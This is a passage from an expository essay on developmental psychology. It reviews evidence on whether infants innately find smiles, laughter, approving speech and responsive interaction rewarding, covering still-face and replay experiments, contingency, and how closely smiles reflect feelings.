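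So two-day-olds could see the difference, but they didn't favour the smile. With only 18 babies, the first experiment could have missed a mild preference, although the average leaned the other way. It also used disgust where Farroni's team had used fear, so it doesn't directly contradict their result. But it does make it more likely that something like the teeth attracted the babies in their experiments.

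| Age | Choice of faces | Which one infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Happy or fearful photograph | Happy |
| Newborn | Happy or neutral photograph, both with direct gaze | Happy |
| About two days | Moving smile or moving disgust | Neither |
| Three and a half months | Smiling or neutral woman | Smiling |
| Three and a half months | Smiling or neutral man | Neutral |

Even a real preference at this age could be learned, as Rigato and colleagues suggested, because most of the faces that lean over a newborn are smiling and looking straight at it. The last two rows of the table, from *Face Gender Influences the Looking Preference for Smiling Expressions* (Bayet, Quinn and colleagues, 2015), make learning seem more plausible. That study tested 25 infants and controlled for simple visual differences between the photographs. An innate attraction to smiles should extend to men's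 faces, but a learned one might not, since infants whose carers are women see many more women smile.

The preference also generally lasts only until about five months and then declines, according to *Are 6-month-old human infants able to transfer emotional information*. *The Relationship between Crawling and Emotion Discrimination in 9- to 10-Month-Old Infants* describes a shift toward looking at fearful faces later in the first year. By then a fearful face is probably the more unusual sight, so the shift doesn't mean that infants stop enjoying smiles.

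By three months, infants seem to respond to more than teeth. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes experiments in which a happy expression helped them recognise a face, but only if the eyes and mouth both looked happy. A happy mouth with angry eyes didn't help. However, infants may have learned this response from seeing faces during those three months.

### Do infants smile to get smiles?

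Babies smile in their first weeks, but mostly while asleep or drowsy. They begin to smile at faces and voices at six to eight weeks, according to *Smiling in time* (Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues, 2026). An infant who returns a smile has therefore had more than a month to learn that smiling people bring milk and cuddles.

Researchers can use the exchange of smiles to study reward, because infants can influence how much their mothers smile. Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015), in *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, analysed weekly recordings of 13 mothers and their infants, made when the infants were 4 to 17 weeks old. They used inverse optimal control, a method from robotics for inferring a goal from behaviour. They first built a statistical model of how a mother's smiling depended on her infant's. They then calculated the timing of infant smiles that would best achieve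 each of four possible goals, and compared it with what the infant actually did. The goals were both partners smiling, only the mother smiling, only the infant smiling, and neither smiling.

For 10 of the 13 mothers, the best match was the goal of smiling together. For 11 of the 13 infants, it was the goal of having the mother smile while the infant did not. An infant who never smiled would get more of this at first, but the mother would give up after a few seconds. The infants' timing seemed to balance having the mother smile alone with keeping her from giving up. If the mother was still smiling when an infant stopped, the infant most often started again after about a second, which helped to keep her smiling.

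The team tested this strategy on 32 students with a childlike robot called Diego-San. Each student spent three minutes with each of four programs. One used the infants' timing, another copied the student's expression, a third replayed smiles from an earlier session regardless of what the student did, and the last combined the infants' timing with some copying. As intended, the infants' timing produced the most time in which only the student smiled. However, students liked the robot more the longer they and the robot smiled together, with a correlation of 0.57.

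The robot test shows that the timing works on adults, but it can't show that infants want what the program was built to want. Ruvolo and colleagues use "goal" in the sense in which a thermostat has one, and they admit that their four options leave out others. For example, infants might like their mothers' smiles whether or not they are smiling themselves, but find it tiring to smile. If $m$ and $i$ are 1 when the mother and the infant are smiling and 0 when they aren't, such an infant would have the reward

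$$r = m - ci$$

where $c$ is the cost of the infant's own smile. The best state for this infant is also the one in which only the mother smiles. This seems a more natural description of a social reward than a special wish to be smiled at while keeping a straight face.

Salvadori and colleagues partly replicated this result with 58 infants, filmed at four and eight months for two minutes each with their mother, their father and a stranger. Infants started smiling at almost three times the rate when the adult was already smiling. Once both were smiling, the infants stopped at about eight times the adults' rate, leaving the adult smiling alone, as Ruvolo and colleagues would expect. But Salvadori and colleagues suggest that smiling together is exciting and infants stop to calm down, which would make the mother's lone smile a side effect. Daniel Messinger worked on both projects, so they are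 not entirely independent.

The study also found that infants returned a stranger's smile at only about three-quarters the rate they returned their mother's, even though the strangers held their smiles for longer. That would be surprising if a smile had a fixed innate value, and it suggests that an infant's history with a person adds a lot to the value of that person's smile. The adults smiled 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on who they were and the infant's age. If a mother smiles most of the time whatever her infant does, the infant can learn very little from a smile about which act pleased her. She probably smiles less when she isn't playing in front of a camera, so her smiles may be more informative during the rest of the day.

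### What adults will give up for a smile

O'Doherty and colleagues (2003) measured reward more directly by scanning adults' brains while they looked at faces. Attractive faces activated the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that responds to the value of many kinds of reward, and the response was stronger when the face was smiling. This is consistent with smiles being rewarding, but it doesn't show that their value is innate, because the area also responds to money, whose value everyone has to learn.

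Heerey and Shore (2011), in *The value of genuine and polite smiles*, tried to find out how much a smile is worth. MSNBC's *How to spot a fake smile* describes the experiment, in which 36 undergraduates won money from four opponents. Whenever a player won, the opponent gave either a genuine or a polite smile. When the players later chose whom to play against, they preferred opponents who smiled genuinely, even when the polite ones were more likely to pay out.

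Such choices can be used to estimate how much money a smile is worth to a player. Suppose, for illustration, that a win pays 10 pence and that the player wins 60 percent of the time against an opponent who smiles politely, but 50 percent of the time against one who smiles genuinely. Choosing the second opponent then costs the player a penny on average, so a player who keeps doing it must value the genuine smiles at least a penny more than the polite ones. The same reasoning applies to any odds.

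The opponents smiled at something the player had done, so their smiles were closer to approval than a happy face in a photograph is. But each smile also signalled that the player had won money, and a genuine smile may have made the win feel more certain or the opponent seem more honest. A smile can apparently lead people to pass up the choice that would otherwise be best for them. In *Researchers measure the value of a smile* (2011), a Bangor University news release, Heerey suggests that a new car might seem a better bargain if the salesperson's smile is genuine.

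Heerey later found that people anticipate genuine smiles but not polite ones. In Bangor University's *People Anticipate Others’ Genuine Smiles, But Not Polite Smiles*, she takes this as a sign that the processes that guide responses to reward also guide moment-to-moment social behaviour. The result would be the same if people had learned to find genuine smiles rewarding. By the time they reach university, they have had about twenty years to discover that someone who smiles genuinely usually treats them better than someone who is being polite. The experiments provide good evidence that adults find smiles rewarding, but almost none about whether smiles are innately rewarding.

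### Recognising laughter

People laugh in every known society, and laughter resembles the panting sounds that chimpanzees make when they play. It also seems easier to recognise than other sounds of pleasure. *Laughter and culture* (Bryant and Bainbridge, 2022) describes work by Sauter and colleagues (2010) with British people and the Himba of Namibia. Each group recognised the other's laughter as a sign of amusement or tickling, but did not reliably recognise the other's sounds for other positive emotions. A different team later studied the Himba and found little agreement on most emotions, but laughter was again an exception. Even when Himba listeners described American laughter in their own words, they mentioned amusement far more often than any other emotion.

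Listeners can also tell friends from strangers by their laughter at better than chance. In *Detecting affiliation in colaughter across 24 societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2016) played 966 listeners, from students to hunter-gatherers, 48 clips of two Americans laughing together, each about a second long. Half of the pairs were friends and half had just met, and the listeners had to say which were which. Average accuracy ranged from 53 to 67 percent across the societies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In every society, listeners also guessed too often that two women were friends.

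A cue this weak can still be useful to someone who hears it often. If a listener is right 60 percent of the time about friends and strangers alike, a friendly-sounding laugh multiplies the odds of friendship by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Five such laughs would multiply the odds by about 7.6 if they were independent. In a later experiment, *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech* (Bryant, Wang and Fusaroli, 2020) found that listeners identified friends more accurately from a few seconds of shared laughter than from a few seconds of two people talking at once.

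The results across so many cultures mostly show that people everywhere *produce* similar laughter. They don't show that people recognise it innately, because a Himba child who learned what laughter means from Himba adults could also understand a laughing American, as long as both groups laugh in much the same way. Evidence that listeners don't have to learn this would need to come from infants.

*Five-month-old infants detect affiliation in colaughter* (Vouloumanos and Bryant, 2019) tested infants with the same kind of recordings. In the first experiment, 24 infants saw a checkerboard and heard a series of laughs that continued until they looked away for two seconds. They listened for an average of 10.7 seconds to friends laughing and 9.6 seconds to strangers. Looking kept the sound going, so this is a little closer to a test of reward than most looking experiments, although the infants may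 not have noticed that they controlled the sound.

In the second experiment, another 24 infants first watched a silent video of two women. In one version the women turned to each other, smiled and waved, and in the other they turned their backs and crossed their arms. The infants then saw a still picture of the women while the laughter played. They looked for 14.0 seconds when the laughter didn't suit the scene and 12.6 seconds when it did, as if the mismatch had surprised them.

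The researchers suggest that people may have evolved a way to detect friendship from voices, but they also offer a simpler explanation. The friends' laughter was higher in pitch and more variable, much like motherese, so infants may just have heard it as more positive. It would still be a valence cue in that case. But both experiments compared one kind of laughter with another, so they don't show whether infants find laughter itself rewarding. Five-month-olds have also usually heard plenty of laughter.

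The results are also fragile. Vouloumanos and Bryant calculate that, if the true effects were as large as the ones they measured, each experiment had a 66 percent chance of detecting its effect. The chance that both would do so was about 44 percent. They also excluded 10 infants from the first experiment and 19 from the second, mostly because the infants hardly looked away from the screen. A larger replication might well find a smaller effect or none.

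### Approval, play and mockery

Even if infants recognise laughter innately, it may not be a sign of approval. Byrnes argues in *A Theory of Laughter* (2023) that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like the bow a dog makes to invite another dog to chase it. Young animals play to practise for fights and other dangerous situations. Because a play-fight looks like a real one, both animals benefit from a signal that neither means harm.

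Byrnes proposes a simple innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that triggers laughter. It needs some evidence that the situation is dangerous or important, of the kind that raises the heart rate, and at the same time stronger evidence that it is safe. If $d$ stands for the first and $s$ for the second, people tend to laugh when

$$0 < d < s$$

Tickling is the clearest example. A hand near the throat sets off a defensive reaction, but knowing that the hand is a friend's is evidence of safety. If the tickling gets too strong, $d$ overtakes $s$ and the person pushes the hand away. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them. In conversation, embarrassment or surprise can take the place of physical danger.

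The theory uses few assumptions to explain a lot, perhaps too much. One reader of *A Theory of Laughter* objected that someone narrowly missed by a car feels danger and then relief, yet doesn't laugh. Byrnes answered that the person stays on edge for minutes or hours, so the feeling of safety comes too late to overlap with the danger. It is hard to check replies like this without an independent way to measure $d$ and $s$, and Byrnes accepts that critics could fairly accuse him of special pleading. His original circuit also required a social situation, but he dropped this condition because, together with his views on autism, it implied that autistic people should never laugh. He hasn't identified the neurons, but rats whose cortex has been removed still play almost normally, which fits his view that the circuit lies deeper in the brain.

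On this theory, a laugh means roughly "I'm stirred up but I feel safe", and the listener has to work out why. Byrnes imagines a schoolchild who has dropped a contact lens and asks a passer-by for help. The passer-by laughs and says they won't help a loser. The laugh reveals that the passer-by feels safe, because the schoolchild's trouble is no threat to them. He contrasts this with a spouse who laughs along with a complaint about work, which comes across as sympathy. A baby who detected only that someone was laughing couldn't tell the two laughs apart.

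Plate, Flum and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting social cues conveyed by laughter and associations with callous-unemotional traits*, note that adults can often tell friendly laughter from derisory laughter and adjust their behaviour accordingly. They tested children aged three to five because this ability matters for making friends and little is known about how it develops. Babies may not need it, since the people who laugh around them are usually playing with them and rarely mocking them. An approval drive that started from laughter would therefore work better in infancy than at school age.

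Byrnes expects animals to have evolved innate mechanisms for noticing play signals as well as producing them, because a play signal is useful only if others respond to it. If human laughter is such a signal, people should have an innate detector for it, though he doesn't draw out this implication in his later work on approval. The detector would be an exception to his general view that people learn to read pleasure, and his objections to innate detectors for facial expressions don't count against it. It would register that someone is playing, but an infant would still have to learn when play amounts to approval.

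### Approving and prohibiting voices

The melody of motherese depends on what the parent is trying to do. Approving speech tends to be high and drawn out, with pitch that rises and falls. Comforting speech is lower, with mostly falling pitch, and prohibitions are usually short and sharp. Unlike many smiles, "Good girl!" in an approving tone is addressed to the infant and normally follows something she did.

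Anne Fernald studied these melodies in *Approval and disapproval* (1993), a series of five experiments with 120 five-month-old infants who were used to English. She played them recordings of approving and prohibiting speech. To test whether their responses depended on familiar words, she included nonsense English, German, Italian and Japanese. She also played both kinds of speech as English speakers had addressed it to adults. She measured how long the infants looked toward the side the sound came from, and whether their faces showed pleasure or displeasure.

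The infants smiled slightly more at approving speech and looked unhappy slightly more often during prohibitions, but their looking time didn't consistently differ. Their expressions differed in this way for English, nonsense English, German and Italian, but not for Japanese, and not for speech to adults, even in English.

The result with nonsense rules out recognition of particular words. The failure with Japanese is harder to interpret. Perhaps the Japanese recordings had less pronounced changes of pitch, which would give a detector tuned to pitch a weaker signal. Or perhaps infants learn the melodies of English and can apply them to German and Italian, which sound more like English. Five months is long enough to learn them, especially as parents use each melody in its own kind of situation, such as approval during play and smiles, or a sharp "No!" just before someone takes something away.

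An unlearned response is also plausible, because in many animal species low pitch tends to signal aggression and high pitch friendliness (Trainor and Desjardins, 2002). A crude innate rule that high voices are good would work fairly well on human parents. It can't explain all of Fernald's results, because speech to babies is generally high-pitched, but a rule that also took account of loudness and abruptness might.

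Newborns provide a better test, but the evidence is mixed. In *First Sounds of Emotion*, 43 newborns sucked on a dummy while hearing questions, commands and statements in happy, neutral and sad voices. They sucked less during the sad and neutral voices than the happy ones, whatever the type of sentence, so they responded to the emotion separately from the melody that marks a question or an order. But their sucking didn't control which voice they heard, so the experiment can't show that they wanted to hear the happy one. Babies whose mothers had more depressive traits also responded less to the sad and neutral voices. This could be because of what the babies had heard before or just after birth, or because they and their mothers share an inherited temperament.

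Other research points more strongly to learning in the womb. Newborns of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking mothers responded differently to different emotions in speech only when they heard their mother's language. An innate detector for tone of voice should have worked in both languages. A fetus could learn the connection if its mother's body changes in ways it can sense when she speaks with feeling. Newborns of deaf parents could therefore provide a useful test. They prefer motherese to ordinary speech, and if they also responded differently to approving and prohibiting voices, that would be much better evidence that the response is innate.

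Fernald's experiments come closer than the work on smiles and laughter to identifying a cue for approval itself. The infants reacted to approval only in the kind of speech that adults address to babies, so the cue may combine a sign that someone is pleased with a sign that the message is for the infant. Alternatively, speech to babies may just exaggerate differences in tone enough for them to hear. The melodies are distinct enough that engineers have built a robot that responds to them. However, the infants heard praise from a loudspeaker without having done anything to earn it, so the experiments did not test whether praise works as a reward.

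## The still-face experiment and other tests of responsiveness

Outside the laboratory, parents usually smile at and praise an infant in response to something the infant does. To find out how much these responses matter, psychologists have studied what infants do when they stop. In the best-known procedure, which Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978, a mother suddenly stops responding to her infant but stays where she is.

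In *Autonomic nervous system functioning assessed during the Still-Face Paradigm*, Jones-Mason, Alkon and colleagues (2018) describe the standard still-face experiment. Mother and infant sit about a metre apart for three two-minute episodes. The mother first plays with the infant as she would at home. Then she keeps her face neutral and doesn't touch the infant or respond to it. In the last episode, the reunion, she plays normally again. Some researchers ask the mother to keep looking at the infant during the still face, while others ask her to look just above its head.

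### How infants react

Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009) pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, which Li (2021) describes in *The beginning of infant self-regulation*. During the still face, infants smiled less, looked at the adult less and showed more distress. At the reunion they smiled and looked more, but their distress didn't reliably fall. They still smiled less and were more distressed than in the first episode, a pattern psychologists call the carry-over effect. The reaction was similar in boys and girls, and in shorter and longer versions of the procedure.

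The changes differ a lot in size. Li's team tested 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese infants at about four months, once with each parent. Graham, Blissett and colleagues (2018) pooled seven studies in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*. The table gives their results for infants whose mothers were not depressed.

| Behaviour | Change from play to still face, as a share of time (Graham and colleagues) | Variation that the episode accounts for (Li) |
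|---|---|---|
| Smiling and other signs of pleasure | Down 15 percentage points | 51 percent |
| Looking | Looking away up 16 points | 20 percent |
| Distress | Up 5 points | 7 percent |

The last column shows how much of the variation in infants' scores was associated with the episode, after removing stable differences between infants.

Infants stop smiling much more reliably than they start crying. Depending on the country and the parent, 63 to 70 percent of the infants in Li's study never fussed or cried, though the still face lasted only one minute. Between 58 and 72 percent smiled less once the parent went still, but only 9 to 15 percent showed the full textbook pattern for smiling. The 9 to 15 percent figure understates the effect because the team scored smiling from 0 to 3, and an infant fitted the pattern only if the score fell by at least two points and then partly recovered. An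 infant who went from 1 to 0 and back to 1 didn't count.

The still face also changes infants' heart rhythms. The heart normally speeds up a little with each breath in and slows with each breath out, and a larger swing suggests that the vagus nerve is doing more to slow the heart. Jones-Mason and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found that this swing shrank by about a third of a standard deviation during the still face and grew by about a quarter at the reunion. In three studies of infants from poor or high-risk families, it didn't recover. But the measure is a poor guide to any single infant. In three samples, the swing didn't shrink in about half of the infants, yet they seemed as upset as the others and their hearts also beat faster.

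### Changing the partner

The still face removes smiles, voice, touch and responses all at once, so it can't show which of them the infant misses. Variations on the procedure narrow this down.

Jones-Mason and colleagues report that infants react to a stranger's still face much as they do to their mother's. *Universality without uniformity* (2022) used an experimenter as the partner and tested three-month-olds from the German city of Münster and from Kichwa families in rural Ecuador. The time infants spent looking at the experimenter fell by 1.00 standard deviation in Münster and by 1.78 in Ecuador, a difference the researchers had not expected.

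Parents distracted by phones provide a more natural test of how infants respond when a partner looks away. In *Tiny Screens, Big Impact*, Dinzinger, Greif and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 65 mothers with infants who were about six months old. In one episode, the mother kept her face still. In another, she interrupted the interaction to do a crossword on a smartphone, but could still talk to her infant and touch them.

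Infants protested for 7 percent of the time during play, 28 percent while the mother was on the phone and 32 percent during the still face. Mothers on the phone touched their infants soothingly almost as much as before, but looked at them for only 8 percent of the time, down from 88, and talked for 32 percent, also down from 88. The touch and talk that remained did little to make up for what was lost. Dinzinger and colleagues suggest that a phone is slightly less upsetting than a still face because the infant can see why the mother has stopped. The touch and talk, which the still face lacks, could equally explain the difference.

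Infants can also become upset when their mother is lively but attending to someone else. *Just a second, mommy’s here* (2025) reviews an experiment in which mothers of ten-month-olds broke off play to answer either text messages or an experimenter's questions in person. Infants became more upset and their hearts beat faster in both cases, though texting upset them more. A mother in conversation has a moving face and an expressive voice, and she may well be smiling, but none of this is directed at her infant.

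van den Heuvel, Mosińska and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal technoference decreases brain-to-brain synchrony during mother-infant interaction*, recorded EEG from 33 mothers and their infants at the same time. When the mothers looked at their phones and ignored the infants, the two brains' rhythms were less in step, and they recovered once play resumed. The change was tiny, from 0.364 to 0.357 in one frequency band on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people who stop moving and talking together also stop sharing many sights and sounds, which could produce such a change by itself.

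### Separating the response from the smile

All of these variations still change what the infant sees and hears. A cleaner test would keep the smiles and voice but remove their connection with the infant's behaviour. One simple measure of that connection is

$$C = P(\text{smile} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{smile} \mid \text{no act})$$

The first term is the chance that the partner smiles just after the infant does something, such as cooing, and the second is the chance that the partner smiles at any other moment. Made-up numbers show how different partners compare.

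| Partner | Chance of a smile after a coo | Chance at other times | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive mother | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Still face | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face with a fixed smile | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recording of a cheerful mother | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A fixed smile shows more pleasure than any real mother does, but it responds to the infant no more than a blank face does. If infants cared only about how much smiling they saw, they should like the fixed smile best. But a frozen smile also looks strange, and infants might dislike it for that reason. A recording of a real mother avoids this problem because it looks natural.

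Murray and Trevarthen (1985) compared live and replayed interaction in infants aged 6 to 12 weeks. Mother and infant first saw and heard each other live over closed-circuit television. The researchers then replayed the mother's side of the exchange, and the infants became upset. Critics replied that infants this young get fussier as any session goes on, and the replay always came after the live exchange.

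Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, answered by adding a second live period after the replay. They also switched between live and replayed video seamlessly, so that no break in the picture could disturb the infant, and replayed a stretch in which the mother had been interacting well. During the replay, the ten two-month-olds smiled less, looked at their mother less and frowned more. When she came back live, they looked at her more again, and seven of the ten became more cheerful. Seven out of ten could easily be luck, but if the infants had just been getting fussier, most should have become less cheerful.

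The finding is not secure. Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998), in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?*, found no sign that two-month-olds could tell a live mother from a replay. One possible reason is that a replay is much harder to detect than a still face. Suppose an infant coos ten times at a recording, with the made-up numbers above. Typically, three of the coos will be followed by a smile by chance. Each of those smiles doubles the odds that the mother is live, since $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and each missing smile multiplies them by $0.4/0.7$. After all ten coos, the odds are about a sixth of what they were, whereas ten unanswered coos at a still face would reduce them to about a ten-thousandth. An infant could therefore be sensitive to contingency and still fail to notice a short replay.

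Other experiments make it plausible that young infants have this sensitivity. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues showed 14 nine-week-olds video of themselves, and the infants responded differently to live and replayed images. By five months, according to *Self or (M)other?*, infants who see their own legs on a screen look longer at a recording than at the live picture. Neither result is about another person's pleasure, but infants seem to have a fairly general ability to notice whether what they see depends on what they do, and can apply it to people.

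### Why infants react

Infants might react to a still face because they have lost their mother's approval, meaning her pleasure in what they do. If Nadel's result is right, just seeing her pleased is not enough, because a replay in which she is plainly enjoying herself doesn't keep them content. That is consistent with infants wanting approval, since the smiles in a replay come at the wrong moments to be responses to the infant.

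To test that version, an experimenter could respond promptly to everything the infant does but show no pleasure. Infants should lose interest if they want approval, but keep smiling if they want only responses, as two-month-olds do at a mobile that moves when they kick. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* (2025) reviews a study in which infants with more responsive mothers showed much more pleasure, with a correlation of 0.70 before the still face and 0.64 after it. This is a hint but can't settle the question, because responsive mothers may also smile more, and a cheerful infant is easier to respond to.

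Tronick and colleagues originally explained the infant's reaction as a response to a broken expectation. The mother sits down facing her infant, which normally means play, and then doesn't play. If infants learn this expectation from experience, newborns should hardly react, and infants with less responsive mothers should react less.

Newborns do seem to react to a still face. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 infants in their first four days and again about a day later. Both times, the newborns looked away and cried more during the still face. They stayed upset afterwards, so tiredness may explain some of the crying, as critics suspected of the early replay experiment. If the result holds, infants either start life expecting a partner to respond or learn to expect it within days.

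Studies of infants with depressed mothers test the other prediction, because these mothers are on average less sensitive and more withdrawn. In the studies that Graham and colleagues pooled, these infants, aged three to five months, reacted to the still face about as much as other infants did. The estimates are too rough to rule out a learned expectation, though the similarity seems to count against one. For signs of pleasure, the drop could differ between the two groups by about 6 percentage points, compared with a usual drop of 15. For distress, the margin of error is more than twice the size of the usual effect. The comparison is most precise for looking away, where the two groups hardly differed.

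The infants of depressed mothers also showed slightly *more* pleasure during the still face. Graham and colleagues suggest that they had learned to smile harder to win back a withdrawn mother, or that smiling helped them cope. The difference amounted to only about one percent of the time, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. Depressed mothers also differ a lot from one another, and many of their infants have other people who respond to them.

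A third explanation is that young infants can't calm themselves well and rely on a partner to help. The still face takes that help away just when they need it. If so, touch should soften the reaction, and infants should recover as the pair start responding to each other again.

Touch seems to help. Jones-Mason and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldman and colleagues (2010) in which some mothers were free to touch their infants during the still face. Those infants' heart measure fell less and almost returned to normal at the reunion, while it stayed low in infants whose mothers had not touched them. But touch also signals that the mother hasn't really gone away, so this result fits the other explanations too.

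The prediction about recovery has less support. Simply Psychology's *Mother-Infant Synchrony* describes a study of 77 mother-infant pairs by Somers and colleagues (2025). After the still face, mothers' expressions of pleasure followed their infants' more closely than before, perhaps to repair the break. But infants in the pairs that became better coordinated did not get over their distress any faster. Infants may enjoy coordinated smiling but calm down through other kinds of help.

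Many infants also stop smiling without needing to be calmed. In *Behavioral and facial thermal variations in 3-to 4-month-old infants* (2015), infants looked around more during the still face and showed no distress. Their faces grew warmer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were not stressed. The researchers conclude that the infants had noticed the breakdown in the usual exchange. The sample was small, but the result fits Li's finding that most infants didn't cry.

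The three explanations can all be partly right. Broken expectation best explains why infants smile and look at the partner less, which is the most reliable part of the reaction. This explanation also applies when the partner is a stranger, and it doesn't require infants to have any idea of what the partner feels. Loss of help probably matters more for the minority of infants who become distressed, and for how long they take to recover. Loss of approval may also play a part, but so far nothing in the reaction requires that explanation.

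### Contingency and forged approval

These results are awkward for Byrnes's formula for social reward, $R = g \cdot f \cdot s \cdot p$. A replay shows the infant a friendly person's face, a gaze directed at the camera, and obvious pleasure, so the gate $g$ should open and the reward should be about as large as in the live interaction. If infants enjoy a replay less, something else must lower the reward. The circuit may contain a separate factor for contingency, or a responsive partner may be more exciting, in which case contingency works through the arousal term $s$ and the formula doesn't need to change. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe's proposal that responsive interaction is itself the reward would explain the result more directly.

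Infants also seem to check whether a partner is responsive. In *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* (2018), infants from the age of three months vocalised for longer when their mother's face went still. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to restart the exchange. Some of it may have been protest, but like the knocking of Csibra's prisoner, it can still test whether a partner is there, because one who is will usually answer.

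By a few months of age, infants can test a face for contingency, meaning whether it responds to what they do. A photograph of a smiling face should fail this test, since an infant who coos at it a few times without a response has good evidence that nobody is responding. A recording takes longer to detect because some of its smiles will come at the right moment by luck. Contingency is therefore a useful addition to an anchor for approval, which would otherwise depend on cues that a picture can supply.

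Even during the live periods of the replay experiments, infants saw their mother only on a screen and heard her only through a loudspeaker, yet they smiled at the picture while it responded to them. A fake that produced the right expressions at the right moments might make them smile too, and that could include the responsive synthetic characters that researchers have built.

The test also doesn't measure approval, because $C$ shows whether a partner's smiles depend on the infant, and a partner can arrange that without being pleased. A mother who is delighted with her infant but busy with a message scores close to zero. A device that answered every coo with a smile would score 1, well above the 0.4 of the responsive mother in the table. If infants preferred the most contingent partner, they would choose the device. The five-month-olds who looked longer at a recording of their legs than at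 the live picture may have grown less interested in things that respond perfectly. That would give some protection against such a device, but its designer could get around this by making it miss a few coos.

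## Experiments with posed smiles, forced laughter, pictured eyes and synthetic faces

A device that smiled whenever an infant cooed would be faking approval, because it would produce the sign without the pleasure that normally accompanies it. People do the same when they smile out of politeness. The harm a fake sign does depends partly on how reliable the genuine sign is. If people often smile without being pleased, and often feel pleased without smiling, a smile detector will make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it.

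### How closely smiles follow feelings

Psychologists use the term "common view" for the idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) checked this view against the published evidence, including a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected expression in only 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), who had carried out that meta-analysis, looked separately at studies of complete expressions and found an average association of 0.13.

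People who have just won a judo match are presumably pleased, but in one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise as well as the corners of the mouth. All eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Whether the winners were facing an audience predicted their smiles better than their reported happiness did.

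Supporters of basic emotion theory interpret the same results differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) points out that the association Durán and Fernández-Dols found is larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology. It also objects that their main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments.

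Comparisons within one person matter most for approval, because an infant watches the same few faces thousands of times. They also give higher correlations between feeling and expression. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, tennis players' positive feelings after winning a point correlated with their positive expressions at 0.58. This means feeling and expression shared about 34 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation), compared with 10 percent for a correlation of 0.31. But people may show more of what they feel on a tennis court than at a desk.

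Poor measures of emotion could also make the link look weaker than it is. Barrett and colleagues stress that no objective measure can identify an emotion, so researchers have to rely on what people report or on what a situation ought to make them feel. If these indicators are often wrong, the correlation will be low even when facial expressions closely match feelings.

How often people smile when they are *not* pleased is just as important, and most studies don't report it. A smile multiplies the odds that someone is pleased by

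$$\frac{P(\text{smile} \mid \text{pleased})}{P(\text{smile} \mid \text{not pleased})}$$

Suppose a mother smiles 35 percent of the time when she is pleased and 5 percent of the time when she isn't. Seeing her smile then multiplies the odds that she is pleased by seven. If she smiled 35 percent of the time either way, her smile would be no evidence that she is pleased. So smiles can still be a useful sign of pleasure when they are infrequent, as long as false smiles are less frequent.

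Both sides have made some concessions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro, who defend basic emotions, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in voice, gaze, touch and movement. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study expressions in everyday behaviour. Their main result is the title of their article, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, which Bownds (2020) also uses as the title of his blog post. The result is about the situations in which people make each expression, but people in the same situation can feel differently. Byrnes, who reviewed the wider dispute in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, thinks that Barrett and her main opponent disagree much less than they believe.

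Happiness seems to be one of the easier emotions to read. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors portrayed 13 kinds of emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions.

### Smiles that approve and smiles that belittle

A smile can also be sincere without being friendly. In *Functionally distinct smiles elicit different physiological responses in an evaluative context* (2018), Martin, Abercrombie and colleagues distinguish reward smiles, which show approval of what someone has done, from affiliation smiles, which reassure, and dominance smiles, which claim higher status. They asked 90 male students to each give three short talks about themselves to a man watching by webcam. After each talk, the student saw one clip of the man smiling and one of him doing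 something neutral, such as scratching his face. Each student saw only one kind of smile.

The team measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in the students' saliva. The total rise averaged 19.4 on the team's scale after dominance smiles, 2.4 after affiliation smiles and 1.2 after reward smiles. Half an hour after the talks, only the students who had seen dominance smiles still had more cortisol than before. A detector that responded to any upturned mouth would have counted all three smiles as approval, so $p$ in Byrnes's formula would have been positive for dominance smiles when it should have been negative.

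The experiment had no group without smiles, so it can't show that approving smiles calmed anyone. It also tested only men, and the team considers the sample rather small. It doesn't show that the distinction is innate either, because the participants were university students with long experience of scornful smiles. In *Dynamics Matter*, people could sort the three types of smile, but less accurately for affiliation smiles than for the other two.

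The team had recorded every clip in advance but told the students that face-recognition software had picked out the man's spontaneous reactions to their talks. His smiles were therefore not contingent on anything the students said, yet their bodies responded as if he had judged them. An adult who has heard a plausible story may not check for contingency, especially when the reactions arrive after the event, although two-month-olds may notice when their mother is replaced by a recording of her that doesn't respond to them.

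### Posed smiles and the Duchenne marker

The Duchenne smile was once the best candidate for a smile that nobody could fake. Pulling up the corners of the mouth on purpose is easy, but raising the cheeks, which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes, was thought to happen only when a person felt real pleasure.

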